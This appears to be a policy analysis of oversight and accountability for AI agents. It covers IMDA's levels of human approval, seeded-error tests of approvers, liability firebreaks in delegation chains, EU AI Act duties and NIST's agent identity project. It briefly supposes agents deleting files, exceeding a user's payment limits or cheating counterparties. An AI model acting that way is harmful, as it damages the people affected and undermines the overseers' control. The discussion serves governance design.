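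A company can already restrict what its agent is able to do. A customer-service agent that can only look up products and answer questions can't do much harm, whoever contacts it, but it lacks most of the flexibility that makes agents attractive. The alternative is to join voluntary systems for identity and reputation, most of which are immature. Reid and colleagues note that agents have no widely trusted equivalent of Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates to websites.

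Chan, Wei and colleagues propose several parts of such an infrastructure. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a person or company. Certification lets others verify claims about the agent, such as how it behaves or what safeguards it has. An agent ID distinguishes one running agent from another and can carry this information. A supplier could use it to find out which company a payments agent is linked to. The supplier would still need evidence that the agent was authorised to make the purchase, and would need the company to be able to pay if something went wrong.

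### When a person must approve

IMDA starts with the deployer's choice of what an agent can do. It separates an agent's action-space, the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. A company can limit either one. The payments agent might have access to the bank but follow a strict procedure, or it might plan freely but only be able to create drafts. IMDA notes that several specialised agents can each have their own permissions, which is an advantage over one agent with many tools.

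IMDA describes four levels of human involvement:

- The agent proposes, and a person reviews and approves every action.
- The agent and the person work together, with approval at significant steps.
- The agent works alone and needs approval only at critical steps or failures.
- The agent works without approval, and people may audit its actions later.

A company at the third level might require approval only for payments above a set amount. That would be a mistake in the vendor-payment example, because the employee reserved the right to approve every payment. The company's general rule can't replace the limits of a particular request, so a system needs both.

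The framework also tries to prevent automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily. Version 1.5 recommends monitoring how often approvers override an agent and how quickly they respond. These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous, because an approver who rejects 1% of payments may have an excellent checking agent or may be approving them without reading them.

Reid and colleagues suggest a better test: inserting known errors into the approval queue. If the company adds 20 forged invoices in a month and the approver catches five, it knows that she misses most forgeries, whatever her override rate. They also recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

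That rule would help the approver with 400 requests a day, because the agents would have to wait for her. It would also make the manager who set the limit partly responsible. The advice draws on established research on people who supervise automation, but Reid and colleagues don't report a trial in a multi-agent system. IMDA has added case studies from companies, which can show that a practice is workable but not how much harm it prevents.

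### A fixed owner or responsibility that follows control

The proposals disagree about whether responsibility should stay with one party. Reid and colleagues want each agent to have a named owner before it starts work. IMDA wants organisations to divide responsibilities among their own staff and outside suppliers, and the latest version of its proposal distinguishes the company that provides an agent platform from the company that builds an application on it. Under the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

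Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as a transfer of authority that also involves responsibility and accountability. They worry that a long chain of delegation spreads responsibility so thinly that nobody is accountable for the result. They propose a liability firebreak, a point in the chain set in advance by contract. There, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, without passing it on, or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

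Suppose company X's orchestrator hires company Y's agent to check a supplier's bank details, and Y's agent wants to pass the work to company Z's agent. At a firebreak, Y's agent would either accept liability for Z's mistakes or ask the employee whether to continue. If Y accepts liability and the check goes wrong, the employee's company can claim from Y without first finding out what happened inside Z. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, than for drafting an email.

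Tomašev and colleagues propose firebreaks, which are points in a delegation chain where someone must accept responsibility before the work continues. For these to work, the agent's operator must have agreed to accept the liability and be able to pay. Someone must also decide where to put them. Too many would lead to approval fatigue, while with too few, the chain may cross several companies before anyone accepts responsibility. Small specialist firms might also lose work, because larger companies wouldn't want to insure their mistakes. The proposal's effects on companies' behaviour remain untested.

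A fixed owner is better for urgent questions. When an agent deletes files, the people affected need to know at once whom to contact and who can stop it, before anyone has analysed who controlled what. Control is a better basis for dividing the loss, because the loss then falls on those who could have prevented the harm. The two approaches are compatible if the named owner has a duty to explain and intervene but doesn't automatically bear the whole loss. Without that distinction, a company could name a junior employee as owner and create another moral crumple zone.

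### Binding rules or voluntary standards

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems to log events automatically. People must be able to oversee the systems, interpret and override their output, and stop them.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a company couldn't meet this duty by assigning it to a clerk who has no power to refuse an action.

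The Act has no separate rule for agents that delegate to other agents. The same basic duties apply to a recruitment system whether it has one agent or five, and the Act doesn't specify that the log must record each handoff or the authority behind it. A system that only pays vendors would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

Many of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The delay also postpones some help for injured people making claims, because a missing log can support a claim under the product liability directive only if the law required the log.

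Voluntary guidance can change much faster than law. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from the country's digital ministry, dates the framework's launch to 22 January. On 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5, which added risks from interactions between agents. It updated that version on 5 June. A legislature could hardly have amended a law in that time, and a detailed law passed in January might have required methods that were out of date by then.

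But guidance depends on companies having a reason to follow it. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations often keep failures quiet to protect their reputations, so public databases contain mostly the dramatic ones. A company that reports an incident bears all the embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to others who avoid the same mistake. Similarly, an operator whose agents cheat has no reason to join a voluntary identity system.

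Binding rules therefore seem most justified for incident reporting and for identifying the company behind an agent that deals with outsiders. There is less need for a law on how a company divides permissions among its own payment agents, because the company bears much of the loss if it gets this wrong. Reid and colleagues identify tasks that no company or voluntary group can carry out alone, such as stopping a failure that spreads across several platforms, but they take no position on legislation and leave the choice of remedy to lawyers and regulators.

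### Existing duties or new ones

NIST's work builds on existing standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols for agents. The same month, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how companies could use existing tools, including OAuth tokens, to identify agents and control their access. The project would link agents to particular users, log their actions and track where prompts and data came from. It would produce a practical guide with working examples built from commercial products, but would not create any new legal duty.

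Many of the controls that agents need are ones companies already apply to employees. Among these, Reid and colleagues list limited permissions, audit trails, checks on suppliers, and the rule that nobody should both initiate and approve an important action. For vendor payments, that rule would mean that the payments agent can't approve its own batch.

However, some assumptions behind these practices don't hold for agents. An agent may act faster than a person can intervene. Hundreds of copies can share one flaw, while employees usually make different mistakes. Dismissal doesn't deter an agent that may exist only for one task. Reid and colleagues therefore argue that some risks need new methods and infrastructure, such as monitoring the agents of many companies at once.

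The questions in the concept paper show that existing standards may also leave gaps inside a single company. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie that action to a person's approval.

An employee may have permission to see an answer based on purchase orders but not one that combines them with salary records. If the records agent can access both, the company needs a rule for the combined answer as well as for each source. Existing permissions often cover one source at a time. Muruaga's check on sequences of actions deals with a related problem.

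The concept paper remains a draft. Its comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April 2026 and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session. Galluzzo, one of the four NIST staff who wrote the concept paper, is due to discuss the feedback and next steps on 10 November.

The first phase of the project would cover agents inside companies and public agencies, where organisations can see and control most of what happens. It would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, although later phases might include public-facing agents. A guide with this scope could help a company control its own payments agent, but wouldn't tell it how to deal with an unknown supplier's agent.
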